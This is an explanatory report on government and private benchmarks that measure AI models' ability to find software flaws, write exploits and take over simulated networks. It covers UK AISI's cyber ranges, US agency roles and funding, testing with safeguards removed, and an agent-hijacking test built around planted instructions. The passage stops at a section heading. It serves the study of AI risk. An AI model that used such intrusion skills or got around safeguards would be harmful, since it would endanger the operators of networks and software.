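# Government-run benchmarks for the cybersecurity performance of AI models

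## What a government cyber benchmark is and who runs one

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview tried to take over a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and UK AISI counted how many the model completed in each of ten attempts. The model completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

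A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that testers can compare one model with another. Since 2023 governments, mainly those of the UK and the US, have built and run benchmarks to measure how well AI models find software flaws, turn those flaws into working attacks and break into networks. In most cases developers choose whether to submit their models.

Models' scores can be compared only if the test is fixed. In the UK test, the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for the top model. Those averages are comparable because both models faced the same network and had the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

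### The basic terms

Government testers are mostly interested in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers add a scaffold that lets it carry out attacks. The scaffold is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps a record of earlier attempts and gives the model another turn.

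Released models are also trained to refuse harmful requests and come with filters that block them. Testers often have these safeguards reduced or removed to measure what the model can do if someone gets past them. The score then describes a version of the model that ordinary customers don't use. UK AISI includes this warning with its December 2026 results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

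The tasks vary widely in size. A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle with a string of characters hidden in a target system, and finding the string proves that the solver got in. Security professionals used these puzzles for training and competition long before anyone used them to test language models. They are easy to score, and testers can grade them by difficulty, as UK AISI does on a scale from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI found that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later.

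Many of these puzzles require an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Some benchmarks test only the ability to develop exploits. One of these, ExploitBench, was among the measures UK AISI and its US counterpart used in a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model starts with a known vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit for it. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model could have found the vulnerability itself.

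A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a multi-step attack can run without harming anyone. The network in the opening example is a range that UK AISI calls "The Last Ones". Evaluators use ranges because even a hard puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real intrusion involves a sequence of dozens of actions across many machines. AISI described its two ranges of spring 2026 as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has a foothold, so those scores cover only what happens after a break-in.

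### Probing, benchmarking and licensing

A benchmark is one of several ways to examine a model. UK AISI began its cyber work with chat-based probing, in which a specialist questions a model, follows up on promising answers and forms a judgement. Probing can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a task for. But two specialists will question the same model differently, and neither produces a score that can be compared with a later model's. The distinction between the two methods is a bit blurry for the hardest tests. UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has a fixed goal but no deliberately planted route to it, so the model has to work out its own method.

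In the US, at least, government testing is not a licence, though people sometimes talk about it as one. A licence is a legal permission that a developer needs before releasing a product. President Trump ordered a cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The same section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

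The American benchmark is meant to identify "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities reach a classified threshold. The developer of such a model may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, classes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. It adds that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

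The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes. The federal government also tests AI models, but it sets no such standards for them. Even so, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government can therefore act against a model without a licensing scheme, but its authority to do so does not come from the benchmark.

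### The institutions

The UK founded its institute, UK AISI, in 2023. It evaluates the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, notably by getting access to them before launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its partner for cyber work is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on defending computer systems. The NCSC contributes knowledge of what well-run and badly run networks look like. It helped review the security design of Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and it turns the institute's findings into advice. When the December results were published, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

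In the US, several agencies share the job. The civilian one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025, a change that dropped "safety" from the title, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

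The last name comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. He told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts existing regulations, contracts and presidential actions, so Executive Order 14409 still uses "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so "SI systems" in an American document written after the order means "AI systems".

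NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. The page lists cybersecurity first among these, ahead of biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre assesses both American and foreign models. Some of its other duties seem at odds with the role of a neutral examiner, such as guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

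The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press (AP). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST standing in, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics see this as a risk to the centre's independence, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

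The word "unclassified" in the remit separates this work from that of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency within the defence department. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA evidently wants broad access to AI models, since its deputy director spoke in August 2026 of access to "all" of them, though he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

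CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It helps design the classified benchmark. The order also directs it to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including, where appropriate, the covered frontier models that the benchmark identifies. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisation should do the technical work of developing the benchmark.

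The agencies had worked together before the order. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. CAISI chaired it, and its members included the NSA, CISA's parent department and the departments of energy and defence. So the NSA already had a role in model testing before the order moved the final judgement on cyber capability from a civilian setting to an intelligence agency.

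The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. It also allows the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, to run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. CAISI's voluntary agreements give it no comparable power.

### From the Action Plan to the first results

The White House set out American policy on AI evaluation in *America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, more than 25 of which name NIST. The actions on testing that NIST quotes include supporting the science of measuring AI models and publishing guidelines for federal agencies to conduct their own evaluations of AI systems. The most important action for cyber benchmarks is for NIST to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations".

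The words "maintain" and "update" imply that an evaluation becomes less useful over time. Another recommendation calls for research on Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, published evaluations of them, but it concerns censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, so CAISI's assessments of Chinese models' cyber skills go beyond it.

The main events, in order:

- **2023:** the UK founds its institute and begins to track the cyber capabilities of AI models.
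- **2024:** the US AI Safety Institute signs the first American testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **July 2025:** the White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **May 2026:** CAISI adds agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as covered in ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026).
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
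- **August 2026:** the administration finishes its voluntary framework for testing new models, as an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- **December 2026:** UK AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy.

### Ways to supply a benchmark

A government can build a benchmark in-house. NIST's centre did this to test how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by slipping instructions into the material the agent reads. According to NIST, the centre's staff built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The test measures the AI system's own security rather than its skill at attacking others, but building either kind of test poses much the same problems. Building in-house gives the government full control over the tasks, but it requires specialists,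 and a centre with $10 million a year can hire only a small number of them.

A government can also hire the expertise. UK AISI brought in SpecterOps, an American security firm, to help with Zero Energy, but kept ownership of the project. The Jakarta Post reports that the range still took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time the institute used it. Such a test is expensive and may not stay useful for long.

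A third route is to develop a benchmark jointly with a company. Scale AI, a firm that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced a partnership with the US centre in February 2025. In late 2026 it released the first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which it has tested about 30 frontier models. Nothing about the arrangement is specific to chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company gathered the questions and its research lead worked alongside government staff. The obvious worry is that Scale sells services to AI developers while helping to write the tests for their models.

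NIST's centre also has research agreements that let it use outside groups' private benchmarks. Its partners include METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and Carnegie Mellon University. The government doesn't have to build these benchmarks itself, but it depends on somebody else's choice of what to measure.

In a prize contest, by contrast, the organiser writes the tasks and outsiders compete to solve them. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which awarded prize money to teams whose automated systems found and patched flaws in open-source software. Each team built its own scaffold and chose its own models, so the ranking shows which team engineered the best system, but it is hard to tell how much any one model contributed.

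### Who may see the tasks

A government that runs a benchmark has to decide who can see the tasks. It can publish them, so that anyone can run the test and check the scoring. NIST's centre did something close to this when it released its improved evaluation code for agent hijacking. The drawback is contamination, in which published tasks and their answers enter the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores.

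A sequestered test avoids this. The tester keeps the tasks private, runs them on the models and reports the scores. DualChem works this way, despite the word "publishes" in the headline. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, and that Scale had withheld the data for that reason. Outsiders can see the scores but can't check the quality of the questions.

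The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, which means that by law only people with a security clearance can see its tasks. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers are promised some form of result but not access to the tasks. In September 2026 the framework for the reviews was also still confidential, and neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or say whether they had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

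## Should a government run the test? The advocates' case and the objections

Official tests cost public money, and outsiders often can't check the results, so advocates have to explain what a government adds. The case for state measurement is older than today's cyber tests. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously, much as they already measure inflation or road traffic. Clark worked at Anthropic, a company whose systems such a programme would measure.

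They asked governments to do less than governments do now. They wanted officials to test products that any customer could buy, and said they weren't seeking privileged access to companies' internal work. They mentioned attacks on software only briefly, among other security-related capabilities worth tracking. Testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed needs a stronger justification, and think tanks, politicians and some of the companies have since offered one.

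### Tests that companies have little reason to fund

A good test takes specialists and money to build. Everyone who depends on software benefits from knowing what the newest models can do to it, including people who didn't pay for the test. A company that funded the test would bear the whole cost but get only a small share of the benefit. Companies will therefore build fewer good tests than the public needs, and the government should build the rest.

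The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made this argument in May 2026 when it called for a government team to produce "answers the market won't". In an earlier proposal, the institute listed public incentives first among three coordination failures that it thinks justify a government benchmark programme.

The market does supply cyber tests, however. Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released one in June 2026, and Wiz and Vals AI have been developing others, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The Institute for Progress itself says that industry already excels at measuring general capabilities, and its plan assigns few staff to that work. It sees gaps elsewhere, such as in testing whether a foreign model contains a backdoor or whether attackers could exploit AI systems already running inside government.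 The argument therefore supports official tests for specific questions like these better than it supports an official test of general hacking skill.

The cost also depends on how long a test stays useful. The Institute for Progress looks too optimistic about cyber tests when it assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free the engineers for other work. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that tests designed to stay hard for years now saturate within months, meaning that the best models come to solve nearly everything. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it ran. A government that wants a useful cyber benchmark therefore has to keep paying for new ones, which makes the programme more expensive but also makes it less likely that a company would do the same for the public's benefit.

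### Developers that grade themselves

A developer chooses which tests to run on its own model, how to run them and which results to publish, and it has a financial interest in the outcome. Buyers and officials therefore shouldn't rely on its word, and someone without a stake should run the test. Whittlestone and Clark feared that without active government involvement, companies would capture the standards and "mark their own work".

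Later advocates add that outsiders are losing the ability to check AI models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) says a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government tries to catch up, and it calls AI risk a public problem in private hands. A Tech Policy Press article calls the widening gap "verification asymmetry" and recommends that CAISI publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified process.

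Developers do report selectively. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared published scores in August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led one software engineering benchmark in the survey, but Anthropic published no scores on three other coding benchmarks. These omissions did not obviously help Anthropic, since a reader could mistake a strong model for a weak one.

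A developer can have reason to want either a high or a low score on a cybersecurity test. A high score advertises the model to companies that want help finding flaws in their software. It can also bring restrictions, as Anthropic found when the US government imposed export controls on two of its models. An outside examiner would help in both cases.

The argument shows that the examiner should be independent of the developer, but not that it should be the government, which has interests of its own. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. That makes it hard to assume CAISI would judge Anthropic's models neutrally.

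In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA both setting the standard and applying it. To make the test less dependent on both the government and developers, Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. But they do depend on money from the Defense Department, and federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the plan would add a second reviewer without making the test independent of the state.

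### What the security agencies know

A realistic test of attack skill has to reflect how capable attackers work and how good defenders stop them. Some of that knowledge is classified, and only people with clearances can build it into a test. Advocates therefore argue that the government has to take part.

Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to rely on classified data. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave a similar reason for government testing when her company signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026. She said in a statement that Microsoft regularly tests its own models, but CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Hadas Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). In November Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to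 replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

How much the secret knowledge matters depends on which attackers the test is meant to imitate. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Adrian Sanabria (2026), who writes a newsletter for security practitioners, argues that ordinary criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old. Sanabria adds that most companies that suffer break-ins run Microsoft networks with few internal barriers. Anyone can build a copy of such a network. Classified knowledge should matter more for a test that imitates a foreign intelligence service or a well-defended target.

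Some of the expertise is outside government. UK AISI hired a private firm, SpecterOps, to help with its hardest range. The research centres in Liu's proposal already have secure facilities and work with the agencies that the American order tasks with benchmarking. This weakens Gottheimer's point about clearances.

Officials may also fail to get access to the models, and an agency's knowledge improves a test only if its specialists can work with them. CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

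### Early warning

Until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). By testing a model before release, officials can give defenders some of the time they need to fix software and prepare for new kinds of attack. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for governments to track capabilities so that they know when to restrain AI development.

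The Institute for Progress blames the government's hurried response to new AI models in the spring of 2026 on a lack of capacity to anticipate jumps in AI capabilities. After the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

But its own account includes more than a year of warnings that models were approaching this level of skill. Washington heard these warnings but didn't prepare. Gold reported that Anthropic had also briefed senior American officials on what Mythos could do. An official test is most useful when a developer doesn't know or doesn't disclose what its model can do.

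A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models before the government restricted them, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the test results apparently had little influence on it. The British arrangement looks better in this respect because UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which already advises the organisations that have to defend themselves.

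A benchmark could also give officials false comfort. *The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. If officials take a lack of warning from a bad benchmark as proof that nothing has changed, they could be worse prepared than if they had no benchmark.

### Comparing rival models

Developers choose their own tests and conditions, and scores can't be compared when either differs. A single examiner could give every model the same test under the same conditions, so that a customer or minister could see which model is better at attacking networks, and by how much.

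Agarwal and Jain, who work for an Indian government agency, show how little of this can be done with public information. Their survey covers four global frontier models, three smaller global ones and four Indian ones. Only two of the eleven, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had any published cyber score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best published score on CyberGym, at 83.6, and on CVE-Bench, at 93. The two models tied at about 70% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. The survey also rated the maturity of testing in each field and gave cybersecurity 2 points out of 8, with none for independent verification.

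That zero looks too low, because the survey's cybersecurity table leaves out a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, one of the four frontier models. The assessment, from a month earlier, had used ExploitBench. The omission weakens the survey, but the assessment itself supports the advocates' case, because government testers had supplied evidence on a model whose developer, as far as the survey could find, had reported none.

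Comparability is a reason for having one examiner, and a private company can be that examiner. One already tests 30 models side by side.

### The private alternative

The American consulting firm Booz Allen first published its ranking in September 2026 and had expanded it from 18 models to 30 by late October. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), each model controls a real attacking computer and types its own commands, with no other scaffold. The firm repeats each test to allow for luck, and checks the results against network traffic and security logs rather than relying on the model's own report.

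The index is the average of two scores:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. Sanabria says the easy version has planted flaws in a small amount of code, while the hard version uses a much larger program with no planted flaws, so the model has to find ones that Booz Allen doesn't know about. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through an intrusion, from first entry to full administrative control of the network.

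Claude Opus 5 came first in the October update, having gained full control in every attempt. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came seventh. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, while the highest American score was 86. Users can run GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, where no provider can screen or monitor what they do.

This covers much of what advocates want from an official comparison. In *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the AI newsletter The Batch welcomes a standard set of tests but wants the free market, rather than governments, to produce them. It fears that compulsory testing would delay American developers and help incumbents shut out open-source competitors. The current American scheme, however, doesn't make testing compulsory. Free-market opinion is divided. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, argues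 that CAISI has the right focus and needs more capacity.

The best reply to The Batch is that a government may get better access to models. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where Booz Allen didn't have specially authorised accounts. Because the index is an average, a model that scored 80 for finding flaws and zero for attacks, having refused to attempt any, would get 40 overall, the same as a mediocre model that scored 40 on both. A model's score can therefore reflect its willingness as well as its ability. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* itself notes that CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI provide for models with few or no safeguards, so the centre can measure ability more directly. A developer could give a private tester the same access, but it may trust a government more with an unprotected model.

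Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results. Its press release introducing the index (Booz Allen, 2026) also announced Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. Evidence that such attackers are improving helps sell that product. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it gives the firm a conflict of interest similar to that of a developer that grades itself. David Slater, who told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, co-founded Armadin, which sells simulated attacks by AI.

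Other weaknesses would remain even if a government took over the index. Sanabria generally likes its simple design, but he complains that Booz Allen doesn't report what the attacks cost, since an attack that works may still be too expensive for a criminal. He also assumes that the models were tested without defenders or security controls to stop them.

Choosing the test conditions is a harder problem. Booz Allen gave a model it had ranked 15th a scaffold built for attacking, and the model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Identical conditions had made the models comparable, but the ranking reflected those conditions as much as the models. A government that gave every model the same plain scaffold would get a fair comparison but might badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with one of them. If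 it looked for the best scaffold for each model, it would learn more about the danger, but the comparison would then depend partly on how hard the testers tried.

### Staff, computing power and money

The most practical objection is that CAISI doesn't have the staff or computing power of the big technology companies for rigorous testing, as Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold in May 2026. She thought the new agreements with developers could help by providing more resources. But an examiner that borrows resources from the companies it examines becomes less independent of them.

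The centre had still completed more than 40 evaluations by then, on a very small budget. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, bringing its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the budget would pay for just over 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Those people would have to cover biology, chemistry and foreign models as well as cybersecurity.

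Published comparisons of CAISI's funding with UK AISI's use different figures for CAISI, but both imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, based on CAISI's $15 million total, and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at one-eighth of UK AISI's, counting only the $10 million appropriation. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* gives the same ratio.

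| Funding | Amount a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI's 2026 total, with the loan | about $15 million | Institute for Progress |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress | $20 million | Transformer |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million | Institute for Progress |
| UK AISI | about $80–90 million | implied by the ratios in América TeVé and Transformer |
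| A fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | estimate by the Institute for Progress |
| Great American AI Act, a draft bill | $100 million | Transformer |

These sums cover all of each body's work, of which cyber tests are only a part. The institute's $84 million plan allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. Computing takes only 8% of the spending on staff and overheads. If that is right, Ji's point about people matters much more than her point about computers. The institute expects senior researchers to need salaries above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which it puts at $195,200.

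The institute also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing as the UK does. This isn't a very useful comparison, because a test doesn't cost ten times as much to build for a government with a larger budget.

Congress has moved slowly. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters wanted more than $20 million for it, but a House rule capped the amount, according to Transformer. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended giving NIST $547 million less in 2027 than in 2026, including a $249 million cut to its main research account. The Institute for Progress had suggested that account as a source of extra money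 for CAISI.

More money wouldn't solve all of the centre's staffing problems. After Burns's removal in April, his successor left within months, and other staff have also left, according to América TeVé. Specialists who could earn more elsewhere may not want to join a centre with no permanent head.

Many who point out the shortage want to fix it by enlarging the centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently, and proposes a new national centre. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which may be a good sign but may also trouble people who worry about companies gaining influence over the body that tests them. The British example is good evidence that governments can do this work, but the shortage is still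 a reason not to give the American centre more duties on its present budget.

### Scores that look like approval

Some advocates want a government's name on a score because it gives the score weight. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments publish rankings of AI systems, perhaps with a label like Energy Star, which marks energy-efficient products in the United States, so that buyers could make better choices and companies would compete to rank well.

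A cyber score is harder to interpret than a score for fairness or energy use, where more is clearly better or worse. A security team looking for flaws in its own code may want the model with the highest score, while a minister may see the same score as a reason to restrict it. A low score can also mislead, because people may take it as an official finding that the model is safe when the testers failed to bring out its abilities.

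The usual reply is that testers should say exactly what they measured, as UK AISI does when it warns that it tested models with reduced safeguards. This helps people who read the warning, but they would learn much less from a designation published without the underlying results. If the NSA decides that a model isn't a "covered frontier model", outsiders could easily conclude that it is harmless, although they would know only that it fell below a secret threshold.

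American officials have already made testing hard to distinguish from approval. Transformer describes the administration as "delaying then approving" OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though the June order expressly avoids creating a licence.

In *The Law of Evaluation*, the legal scholars Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that governments should rely less on single scores, because static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about how systems perform in the real world. They want governance to rest on continuing evaluation with a basis in law. An official benchmark could be one part of that, but it would be a poor substitute for monitoring systems after release.

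### Helping attackers and guiding training

A good test of attack skill can also be used to improve that skill. Anyone who has the tasks can use them to train a model or improve a scaffold, and the automatic scoring shows at once whether a change has worked. Advocates of benchmarks in general see this as a benefit. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* asks the US government to make benchmarks a core part of its AI strategy partly because they speed up progress. The Institute for Progress claims in its earlier proposal that whenever an evaluation becomes widely used, the capability it measures improves. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% at its launch in 2024 to 25% a few months later.

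This effect is welcome in mathematics, but it is a reason for caution when the skill is breaking into networks, and people who cite it in favour of government benchmarks can't ignore that. Slater told Axios that his company passed the public cyber benchmarks by adding training and human expertise to its agents.

The FrontierMath figures may overstate the effect, because models were improving at many things in those months and the benchmark may have recorded the progress without causing much of it. Whittlestone and Clark describe a case in which a benchmark and a prize weren't enough to produce a skill. Amazon ran an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items from shelves. Whittlestone and Clark understand that the company dropped it because progress had been slower than it had hoped.

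Governments can reduce the risk by keeping the tasks secret, though this means less outside scrutiny. Secrecy stops attackers from practising on the tasks, but a developer that receives its score still learns which kinds of attack its model handles badly. Governments can also award points for repairing a flaw as well as finding it, which would push developers towards work that defenders need. DARPA's contest scored teams on both, which shows that such a test is possible.

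## Choosing what to measure and writing the tasks

The question "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to write a task for. A government can instead test whether a model could guide a beginner through an attack, do an expert's work, attack with no human help, or help people defend their systems. A test that answers one of these questions may provide little evidence about the others.

AI developers have already had to choose what to measure, because many of them publish thresholds at which they will tighten their safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these thresholds. Amazon's concerns a model that helps a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, find valuable new flaws. OpenAI's highest threshold requires the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by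 itself. Magic, a smaller developer, bases its threshold partly on price, so a model can cross it by making new flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find.

Whether a model helps beginners carry out attacks is the hardest question to answer with a benchmark. Ideally, testers would give the same task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare how far they got. A benchmark runs the model alone. If the model completes an attack that way, a beginner only has to start it, so a high score is strong evidence that the model helps beginners. But a model that gets stuck by itself may still explain enough to help a person who is stuck, so a low score doesn't rule out that it helps.

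To answer the question about experts, testers need problems that experts work on, in software that people use. To find out whether a model can attack alone, they need a task with many steps and no hints. A test of whether a model can help defenders has to include repairs.

Jackson and colleagues would treat any benchmark score as one input to a larger estimate of risk, alongside evidence about what attackers do. Their worked example is phishing, which the main public benchmarks for AI hacking skill don't measure.

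### Knowledge questions

The cheapest test is a written exam. The model answers questions, usually multiple-choice, on topics such as encryption methods, and a program checks its answers against a key. A high score shows that the model knows textbook material, but not that it can find a flaw in ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code.

Exams also no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Agarwal and Jain note that several models score above 90 on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, and that the frontier developers they surveyed no longer report it. None of the four cybersecurity benchmarks in their survey is an exam. A government might still use an exam to screen small models cheaply.

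### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag task, the model receives a target, such as a small website or an encrypted file, along with some tools, and must use them to find and submit a hidden string. The best-known public set, Cybench, has 40 puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every one, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. The older Opus 4.5 had scored 89%.

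Anthropic left Cybench out of the five cyber evaluations it reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. OpenAI retired its own set of puzzles because they were saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released that September.

The UK's puzzles have lasted longer. AISI has used a set of 70 narrow tasks, which cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and working out what a compiled program does. On its expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. (The Mythos figure is a little below the 73% that UK AISI gave in April.)

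Each puzzle is designed to have a solution, and the solver knows this. The programs are also fairly small. A high score therefore shows technical skill, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a large program that may contain no usable flaw.

### Finding flaws in real code

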